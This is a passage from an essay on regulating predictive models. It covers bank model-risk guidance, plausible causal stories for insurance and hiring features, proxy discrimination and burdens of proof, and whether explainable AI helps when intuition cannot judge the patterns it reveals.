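Much of this changed on 17 April 2026, when the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), withdrew the OCC's 1997 document. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should still consider whether results are reasonable, but the passage on comparing results with real outcomes doesn't include checking them against intuition. It does include using real outcomes to test experts' judgement when a bank has built a model largely on that judgement.

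The new approach fits the psychological evidence somewhat better. The regulators expect managers to raise questions about a model when its results are unexpected, which intuition does well, and they want more of the answers to come from data. But banks are free to ignore the guidance, since it sets no enforceable standards. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

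### A plausible story for insurance prices

American insurance regulators have explicitly defined what counts as a sensible reason. In a 2020 white paper on predictive models, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, suggested that they ask insurers for a "rational explanation" of each feature used to set prices. This means a plausible account, readily understood by an educated layperson, of how the feature is connected to the risk of a loss. The insurer doesn't have to prove that the feature causes losses. The paper is advice, so each state decides how far to follow it.

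The NAIC wanted such stories because they help a regulator defend a decision to consumers, legislators and journalists, and because they increase her confidence that a correlation isn't an accident of the data. A story can help defend a decision, but it does much less to show that a correlation is real, because an insurer could usually explain the opposite result just as well. Regulators could make the test more demanding by asking the insurer to predict the direction of the effect before looking at its claims records.

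Stories about causes also affect what people regard as fair. Many American car insurers charge more to customers with poor credit histories, who tend to cost them more in claims. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the political fight over this practice in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers argued that their credit-based scores were fair because they predicted claims. Legislators wanted to know why the scores predicted claims, and judged the practice by the answer. Charging people more seemed fair if their bad credit came from carelessness, but not if it came from a divorce or a serious illness. Many states let insurers keep using the scores but required exceptions for people who had suffered such misfortunes.

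Those exceptions could be right even if sick and divorced drivers cost insurers as much as careless ones. The legislators were deciding who deserved to pay more, and no test of accuracy could have settled that. But their answer depended on facts about causes that nobody had established. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the scores in 2007, it confirmed that they predicted claims but couldn't determine which proposed explanation was correct.

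### The case for intuitive features

Several legal scholars have argued that the law should require features that people can understand, at least in some settings. Pauline Kim starts from a weakness in American employment law. An employer whose hiring test disadvantages a protected group can defend the test by showing that it relates to the job. Machine learning works by finding correlations, so if a correlation with job performance were enough, almost any competently built model would pass and the law would place no real limit on employers.

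Kim would therefore also require the employer to show that no fault in the data or the model's construction had distorted the results, and that the relationship was "substantively meaningful". For example, she thinks some hidden trait probably explains the finding about web browsers and staying in a job, though it could be a coincidence. She considers coincidence more likely for a reported link between liking curly fries on Facebook and being intelligent.

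Selbst and Barocas object that, for Kim, a relationship counts as meaningful only if people can tell a story about it. The two examples support their reading. Readers can easily imagine a conscientious person installing her own browser, but it is harder to imagine what curly fries have to do with intelligence. That difference comes from the readers' imagination, not the data. However, Kim's demand for sound data and a sound model doesn't depend on any story.

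Grimmelmann and Westreich worry that a strange feature may be a disguised measure of group membership. They argue this in a mock court opinion about a city of talking animals, where the police use a model to choose recruits. The personnel files used to train it include officers' home addresses and favourite pop songs, and naming one song adds 1.8 points to an applicant's score. The police removed each animal's species from the files, but since adopting the model they have hired almost only carnivores. Four officers illustrate the problem.

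| Officer | Group | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The score predicts performance. Officers who scored 150 perform at 150 on average, and those who scored 100 perform at 100. But the officers' diet alone would have predicted their performance equally well. The model may have inferred each animal's group from its address and musical taste, then given every carnivore a high score. An explicit carnivores-only policy would be illegal, and Grimmelmann and Westreich think the police shouldn't be able to reach the same result indirectly.

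In their imaginary court, an employer whose model disadvantages a protected group must show why the model predicts performance. In the song example, the employer might offer evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more, which helps them catch criminals. A story without evidence wouldn't be enough. The court doesn't absolutely require an explanation of causes, but it refuses to accept an "incomprehensible" model as a business necessity.

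Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a different argument about policing in *Plausible Cause* (2017). American police generally need "probable cause" to search a house, and they establish it by explaining to a judge why the facts point to a crime. He observes that these explanations used to make it likely that the police were searching the right house and also let a judge examine the officers' reasoning. A powerful model could make it likely that the police have the right house without giving the judge any reasoning to examine.

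Suppose a program flags ten houses based on a mixture of electricity bills, delivery times and library loans that nobody can interpret, and eight of the houses contain drugs. The program may be more accurate than a detective, but a judge can't tell whether it picked out a family partly because of the books they read. If an officer has to give a plausible account, the judge can weigh privacy and free speech as well as the odds of finding drugs. Brennan-Marquez's argument would therefore hold even if plausible accounts didn't make searches more accurate. Selbst and Barocas's doubts about using intuition to detect false patterns hardly weaken it. But the argument is mainly about the state's power over citizens, so it applies less directly to a lender.

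### Unknown common causes

Selbst and Barocas reply to Grimmelmann and Westreich that a strange feature may be legitimate even if nobody can explain it. A trait that nobody has thought of might affect both an officer's taste in music and her success at catching criminals, in which case the model would be detecting that trait and not her species. Treating every unexplained feature as a proxy for group membership assumes that people could describe such a trait if it existed. The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein discuss give us reason to doubt this, because they relied on signs of infection that medical researchers had not yet described.

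They also argue that a model that accurately predicts a sensible measure of job performance is clearly related to the job, even if its individual features are not.

Their reply shows that the lack of a story is weak evidence against a feature. But even without a story, an employer or lender can often investigate whether a feature is standing in for a group. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 minority borrowers, 20% of whom buy pears, and 1,000 majority borrowers, 80% of whom do. Among all borrowers, 6% of pear buyers default and 9% of the others do, so considering pear purchases would lead the lender to refuse more people from the minority. Two very different situations could produce these figures.

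| | Default rate of pear buyers | Default rate of others |
|---|---|---|
| **All borrowers, in both situations** | 6% | 9% |
| **Pears only stand in for the group** | | |
| Minority | 10% | 10% |
| Majority | 5% | 5% |
| **Pears reflect an unknown common cause** | | |
| Minority | 6% | 9% |
| Majority | 6% | 9% |

If pears only stand in for the group, they won't help predict default among borrowers in the same group, but they will if they reflect an unknown common cause. The lender can check this without understanding why pears matter. Real data would be messier, with some of each effect, and the lender would need more borrowers to be confident of the answer.

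The police model fails this check. It gives Amy and Charles the same score, although Charles performs three times as well. Selbst and Barocas suggest that an employer with such a model could add more informative features until knowing an applicant's group no longer improved the prediction.

The FTC ran a similar check on car insurance in its 2007 study, using data from insurers. Credit-based scores raised the predicted risk of Black customers by about 10% on average. When the researchers controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the increase was still about 9%. So the scores seemed to act only slightly as a proxy for race, even though nobody could explain why they predicted risk.

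That result doesn't make the scores fair. Black customers still paid more on average, and the unknown cause could result from past discrimination. The check can show that a feature is more than a proxy for race, but people still have to decide whether to accept its effects.

### Who should have to prove it

Until someone has run such checks, the law needs a default rule for strange features. It can let companies use them unless someone shows that they are false or unfair, or exclude them unless the company shows that they are sound. Each rule makes a different mistake, and which is worse depends on who suffers from it. If 30 of every 100 strange features are real, the permissive rule would let in the 70 false ones until someone caught them, while the strict rule would keep out the 30 real ones until the company showed that they were sound.

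Grimmelmann and Westreich propose a good rule, that an employer must justify a feature that disadvantages a protected group. The employer has the training data and the model and knows what it decided, while a rejected applicant knows only that she was rejected. If she has to prove that a feature is bogus, an employer can protect itself by never investigating. If the employer has to justify the feature, it has a reason to find out how its own model works, and it may discover a better measure. The rule doesn't apply to models that disadvantage no protected group, so employers could keep using many strange features.

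This answers much of Selbst and Barocas's objection, provided that companies can meet the burden with evidence instead of an explanation. A lender that wanted to use pears as a factor could show that they predict repayment within each group, among new borrowers, and better than less harmful features do. It would not have to explain why they do, and a plausible explanation alone shouldn't be enough. Lenders would still have to give up some real patterns that they had too little data to prove, and a few good borrowers would miss out on loans as a result. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to let a group that already does badly bear the risk of the lender's mistakes.

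Lenders would also need to know which group each borrower belongs to, but Regulation B sometimes forbids them to collect that information. Kim argues that employers should keep such data where they already have it, because deleting it makes bias harder to detect. The animals' police department had deleted species from its files to avoid discriminating, which made its model harder to check.

American employment law already puts part of this burden on employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In credit law, however, the CFPB's April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. Regulation B had included it since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026), a critical account from a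 consumer advocacy group.

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns creditors that applicants may still try to bring disparate-impact claims under the Act itself, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. Numerous states also have their own disparate-impact laws; Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives New Jersey as an example. But under the federal rules as they stood in late 2026, a lender that counted pears in its decisions would have to name them in its refusal letters but would not have to show the CFPB that they were a good reason.

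## Is explainable AI still needed if intuition cannot judge what it shows?

An applicant can't tell from a refusal letter that mentions pears whether they should have counted against her, so people who write about explainable AI have had to decide what else to ask for. Some want developers to explain how and why they built a model. Others would test the model thoroughly without explaining it, or would ask for moral reasons instead of mechanical ones. Others still think people need explanations even when intuition can't judge the patterns in them.

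### Explaining how the model came about

If nobody can tell from a rule whether it is a good one, Selbst and Barocas want its developers to "show their work" through documentation. It should cover the developers' goals and constraints, how those shaped the model, and how people use its output to reach a final decision.

A lender makes choices at each of these stages. A lender that wants to minimise defaults trains the model to predict whether a borrower will repay, while one that wants to maximise profit trains it to predict the profit from each applicant. A lender that hopes to reach people whom other lenders overlook may pay for new kinds of data, because those people often have thin credit records. Costs, competitors, privacy concerns and a shortage of skilled staff limit these choices.

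The lender then decides how to use the predictions, a decision that nobody could discover by studying the model. The lender could automatically refuse everyone with more than a 50% chance of default, or send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept unfairly high interest rates.

An explanation of a model's decisions can leave out a design choice that greatly affects them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, which the hospitals treated as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of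 the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An explanation of one patient's score would have listed sensible features, such as past illnesses and treatments, but would have left out the faulty choice to use predicted costs as a measure of need.

Developers can also use documentation to defend a strange feature. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses more Black applicants than white ones. Nobody can explain why the data would predict repayment, so when the lender's engineer testifies, she can only say that the model found a connection. If the law required intuitive features, the lender would lose. But the engineer may have a good reason, not visible in the model, for using the data. Suppose her team's records contain this comparison.

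| Data used | Borrowers who default | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and repayment records | 5% | 40% | 60% | £2 |
| Those records and social media | 5% | 48% | 61% | £3 |
| Those records and an interview | 5% | 51% | 61% | £60 |

The social media data narrowed the gap in approvals from 20 percentage points to 13 without increasing defaults. A court that banned the data for being strange would widen the gap again.

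The same table shows why complete records may still fail to justify a model. Interviews would narrow the gap to ten points but cost £57 more per application, and no document can settle whether the lender should pay that. Selbst and Barocas accept that costs are hard to judge, and that some models will remain hard to judge morally even when their developers have recorded everything.

Developers also record only what they thought to examine. A team whose X-ray model recognised hospitals by their metal markers could have kept perfect records of its data and test scores without mentioning the markers. A lender that expects a lawsuit has a reason to slant its records, so someone outside the company has to be able to check them. Selbst and Barocas suggest two ways to allow this. Developers could publish a draft statement of the options they considered and rejected, and invite comments before finishing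 it, as American agencies do for projects that affect the environment. Or they could keep the records private unless a regulator or court asks for them.

### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that medicine often does without explanations and shouldn't demand them from AI. Doctors were right to use these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can follow it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol and add that people trust it mostly because they trust the institutions that test and approve medicines.

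A convincing explanation can even be dangerous when nobody has tested the treatment. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The treatment made sense because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but they also killed people. A randomised trial recorded 63 deaths among 755 patients taking one of two such drugs, compared with 26 among 743 taking a placebo.

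But testing a model's accuracy does not show how well people make decisions with it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, raises this objection to London and others who think accuracy is enough. He cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. A hospital that bought the more accurate system because of its test scores could therefore make worse decisions.

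Researchers can meet this objection by testing the people and the AI together, as in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. For the other half, software first scored each X-ray for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas. The results published in January 2026 included cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due.

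| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, and false alarms were about as rare as with standard screening. The trial is strong evidence that this way of using the software was at least as good as standard screening, but weaker evidence that women are better off. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that a later screening would have caught them in time, or that they would never have caused harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow the women for longer and count deaths.

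The trial also involved only one country, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. A hospital elsewhere can't assume the same results, since image models often do worse on another hospital's images. The comparison with aspirin fails here because aspirin's chemistry doesn't change after a trial, while a supplier may update its software every few months and a lender's customers may start behaving differently.

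MASAI didn't entirely do without explanations either. Nobody could follow how the software arrived at a score, but its marks on the image showed radiologists where to look, so they could check for themselves.

The lender could run a trial too, using the pear scorecard for a random half of its applicants and its old scorecard for the rest. If it lent to the same number of people in each half and had fewer defaults with the pear scorecard, it would have good evidence that the new scorecard worked, whether or not pears seemed relevant. The trial wouldn't show whether it was fair to refuse people loans because of pears.

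Some defenders of testing ask for more than accuracy. Buijsman writes that Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma count a system as reliable only if other evidence, including expert knowledge, supports it. They could reject a system that predicted criminality from people's faces, even if it scored well, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as a sign of criminality. That seems a sensible safeguard, but it relies on intuition again. Experts have no knowledge of how pears relate to repayment, so the stricter standard doesn't settle the lender's case.

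### Giving reasons for the decision

Babic and colleagues think the demand for explanations confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that makes the action right. In their example, John donates blood because he thinks he has caught a blood-borne disease and knows the service will test him. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

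They find that courts already separate justifying a decision from explaining what caused it. An American appeals court usually asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the ruling, without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Similarly, if an algorithm places a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney, he is owed a justification, which a list of SHAP scores wouldn't give him. The hospital might instead tell him that other patients need a kidney more urgently or are more likely to survive the operation.

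Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it. They imagine a simple, open algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this rule, and they would stop trusting the algorithm once they did. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand as long as it is reliable and someone can justify its decisions.

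The example also supports the other side, because people could object to the sports car only after learning that the algorithm considered it. If the algorithm had been opaque, patients with red sports cars would have waited longer and nobody would have known why. Some justifications also depend on facts about the model. The hospital can't honestly assure Tom that his race played no part unless it has looked inside the model or tested it.

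The authors stipulate that the car is irrelevant, but in a real system people would have to find that out. Perhaps drivers of red sports cars take more risks and are less likely to keep taking their medication after a transplant, in which case the car would be a crude but real predictor of success. Most people would feel sure the car was irrelevant without any evidence, just as they would with pears.

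People also rely partly on intuition to judge the normative reasons themselves. Babic and colleagues reject the idea that the majority decides what is right, since slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it. They don't think a machine can settle moral questions either. One of them has recommended reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and their largely intuitive judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

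This weakens their proposal less than it may seem to. Whether a hospital should treat the sickest patients first is a familiar kind of choice, and people can judge it without an opinion on which of 5,000 measurements best predicts sickness. Selbst and Barocas's worry about patterns for which people have no expectations mostly concerns questions about prediction. People still disagree about whom to treat first, but they can argue about it with some understanding of what is at stake.

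But the two questions can't always be separated. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it has refused treatment to Black patients four times as often as to white patients. Babic and colleagues point out that the policy might still be defensible if the white patients really were sicker. It would be much harder to defend if the hospital's measure of sickness worked badly for Black patients. Someone has to examine how the measure works to find out which is true, so justifying the policy can depend on the technical investigation that the justification was meant to replace.

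### Why people may still need explanations

Buijsman gives two kinds of reason for wanting explanations, one of which concerns outcomes. A person may accept all the facts in her file but object to what the lender concluded from them. She can't argue against that reasoning if nobody can tell her what it was. Developers who don't know why a system failed may also struggle to correct it.

Explanations may also help people stay alert. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. But answers to such puzzles are much easier to check than predictions about who will repay a loan.

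His other reasons concern how an organisation should treat people, and they apply even if explanations don't improve its decisions. People have an interest in planning their lives, arguing their own case and holding those in power to account. The applicant in the pear scorecard example can't judge whether pears predict repayment, but once she knows that the lender counts them, she can demand its evidence, complain to a politician or go to another lender.

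Buijsman admits that the usual explanations do little to improve people's decisions. He replies that people in the experiments didn't understand the model any better after seeing them, so we can't learn much from the experiments about what real understanding would do. He may be right, but if we assume that every explanation that fails to help didn't produce real understanding, no experiment could show that understanding doesn't help. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. MASAI may be such a system.

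He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision rather than of the AI. He gives three examples of how an opaque system can help while leaving the decision explainable.

- A system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by pointing to the test results.
- In another Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI read each X-ray separately, and either could send a woman for further tests. Doctors made the diagnosis from those tests.
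- A health insurer pays claims automatically when its system gives them a high enough score. An employee examines the rest without seeing the AI's advice, so a person can explain every rejection.

The insurer's arrangement works because customers rarely demand an explanation for being paid. A lender could copy it by approving high-scoring applicants automatically and giving the rest to a loan officer. She could explain all her refusals, but if she were less accurate than the model, she would refuse more good borrowers. The lender also couldn't entirely avoid the pear problem, because some applicants would get automatic approval for buying pears while others had to go through a review.

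Zerilli argues that to judge whether a decision is justified, people often need only a brief account that lets them predict what the system will do in other cases. For example, when a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what its members hoped to achieve, such as protecting nearby parks. Scans of the members' brains would give a more complete explanation but a much less useful one. Since people accept this kind of brief account from officials, he sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that does the same job.

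Such explanations are more than stories because people can test them by making predictions. If the council says it is protecting parks, residents can predict that it will allow a tower in an industrial district, and they will doubt the explanation if it doesn't. A developer can likewise test an explanation of a model by using it to predict the model's output for new applicants.

An explanation can pass this test without describing what the model does. Zerilli allows that it could be useful to say a model scored people by race if that predicted its scores well, even though the model used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The explanation would be unfaithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. The public would learn something important from it about who gets high scores, but it would mislead a developer who was looking for a race feature to remove.

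Zerilli's standard also doesn't resolve the hardest cases. "The model gives more points to people who buy more pears" is brief and predicts the scores very well, but a reader may still be unable to judge whether the scores are justified. He accepts that readers need knowledge of the field to judge a decision from its explanation, and that sometimes the correlation is all that anyone knows.

### Finding faults to test

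People can also use explanations without relying on intuition to judge what they show. The simplest way is to test anything that looks odd in an explanation. Suppose a lender's model has 5,000 features and an analyst has time to investigate 20. An explanation can show her which features affect the scores most, and she can use her intuition to choose among those. If she wrongly suspects a real pattern, she wastes a day testing it, but the lender doesn't lose a valuable pattern, as it would have if she had rejected it on sight.

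This works only if the fault appears in the explanation and she recognises it as worth checking. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial clues and tested whether common explanation methods would expose them. The methods worked poorly when the person using them didn't already know what the clue was, particularly if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also suggested that a sound model was using a false clue. The analyst should therefore use a few of her 20 tests on features that look sensible, because otherwise she will miss faults that match her expectations.

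Researchers can test an explanation by changing the part of the model it describes. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This was much better evidence that the pattern had been labelled correctly than the label's plausibility alone. Buijsman considers this kind of work promising for repairing faults, but warns that changing one part of a network can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

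### Telling people what they could change

An applicant can also use an explanation without having any opinion of the model. Dana, for example, could look for a job that pays the £37,500 she needed. But that income would be enough only if everything else stayed the same. Suppose she finds a new job that pays £38,000. She now gets 152 points for income instead of 120, but loses the 40 points she got for having spent eight years in her old job. Her score falls from 370 to 362, and the lender refuses her again. She could have avoided this if she had seen the whole scorecard.

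Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that this kind of explanation can give an organisation power over the people it is supposed to help. Whoever designs the system chooses which of the possible changes to mention. The person can follow the advice or ignore it, but she can't question it, because she doesn't know the reasoning behind it.

Her most troubling example is a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as turning up on time for appointments, giving up drinking or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Officials already make such demands without AI, but parents can at least argue with an official.

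Pamuk also worries that people who follow the advice will make the system more accurate and therefore harder to reform. That could happen when the advice changes what the system is trying to predict. If the advice rests on a mere correlation, following it is more likely to make the system less accurate. Suppose 100 borrowers buy pears and 5% of them default. Then 50 refused applicants, 20% of whom would default, start buying pears to get a loan. If the lender accepts them all, the default rate among pear buyers doubles to 10%. The lender would soon have a reason to keep its explanation secret or to stop using pear purchases in its decisions.

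She would rather governments justify a whole system in terms the public can understand, by saying what it is for, how it distributes benefits and burdens, and who is responsible for it. This fits well with documentation and with the justifications Babic and colleagues want. But it wouldn't tell Dana how to get her loan, so a lender has good reason to explain that as well.

### Teaching people what a model has found

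The most ambitious use of explanation is to turn a pattern that only a machine can detect into something people know. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan tried this in a 2024 paper on judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network on records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judges' decisions from the defendants' mugshots alone.

The quarter of defendants whose mugshots the network rated most likely to lead to jail were jailed about 20 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. The jailing rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only about five points. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the variation in decisions that the researchers could predict from all their data.

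That showed that judges were responding to something related to the face, but not what it was. Ludwig and Mullainathan found out in stages.

1. They checked whether the network had only rediscovered race, age, sex or traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how attractive or trustworthy a face looks. These explained only part of its predictions.
2. They used a second network to generate realistic faces, then altered each face gradually until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. This gave them pairs of similar faces with very different predictions.
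3. They showed the pairs to people, who learned to guess which face had the higher predicted risk and then described the difference in their own words. Many said that one person looked better groomed.
4. They asked other people to rate real mugshots for grooming, and tested whether the ratings helped predict what the judges had done. Well-groomed defendants were less likely to go to jail.
5. They repeated the process while holding grooming constant. This time people noticed that one face looked fuller or heavier, and defendants with heavier faces were also less likely to go to jail.

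Intuition played an important but limited role here. People used it to name what they saw, and the researchers then used court records to test whether the name fitted. A wrong guess would have failed at the fourth step. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that people working in the justice system did not already know about either feature.

The results are hypotheses about judges, not evidence of which defendants are dangerous. They also don't prove that grooming itself sways judges, because a well-groomed defendant may differ in other ways that a judge can see in court. But a court can now investigate a possible bias that nobody had thought to look for, which it couldn't have done with the network's predictions alone.

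In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess experts some of what AlphaZero had learned about the game. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns, which they called concepts, that separated the plans it chose from those it rejected.

Most of these concepts were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them with two tests that didn't require anyone to judge whether a concept made sense. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded concepts that appeared as readily in human games as in AlphaZero's.

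They then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions or leading contenders. Each grandmaster tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles, studied its solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This evidence is encouraging but very limited. Each player saw only a dozen or so puzzles at each stage, so an improvement of six points amounts to about one more correct answer. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the last puzzles may have been easier for some players. The study also didn't measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

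The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written explanation of any concept. Some of AlphaZero's plans went against principles they had been taught, but AlphaZero's results had already shown how well it played, so the grandmasters had good reason to study those plans. A lender could probably train its credit officers in the same way to predict the pear scorecard's scores. But unless the lender had first shown that the scorecard worked on new borrowers, it might only be teaching the officers a mistake.
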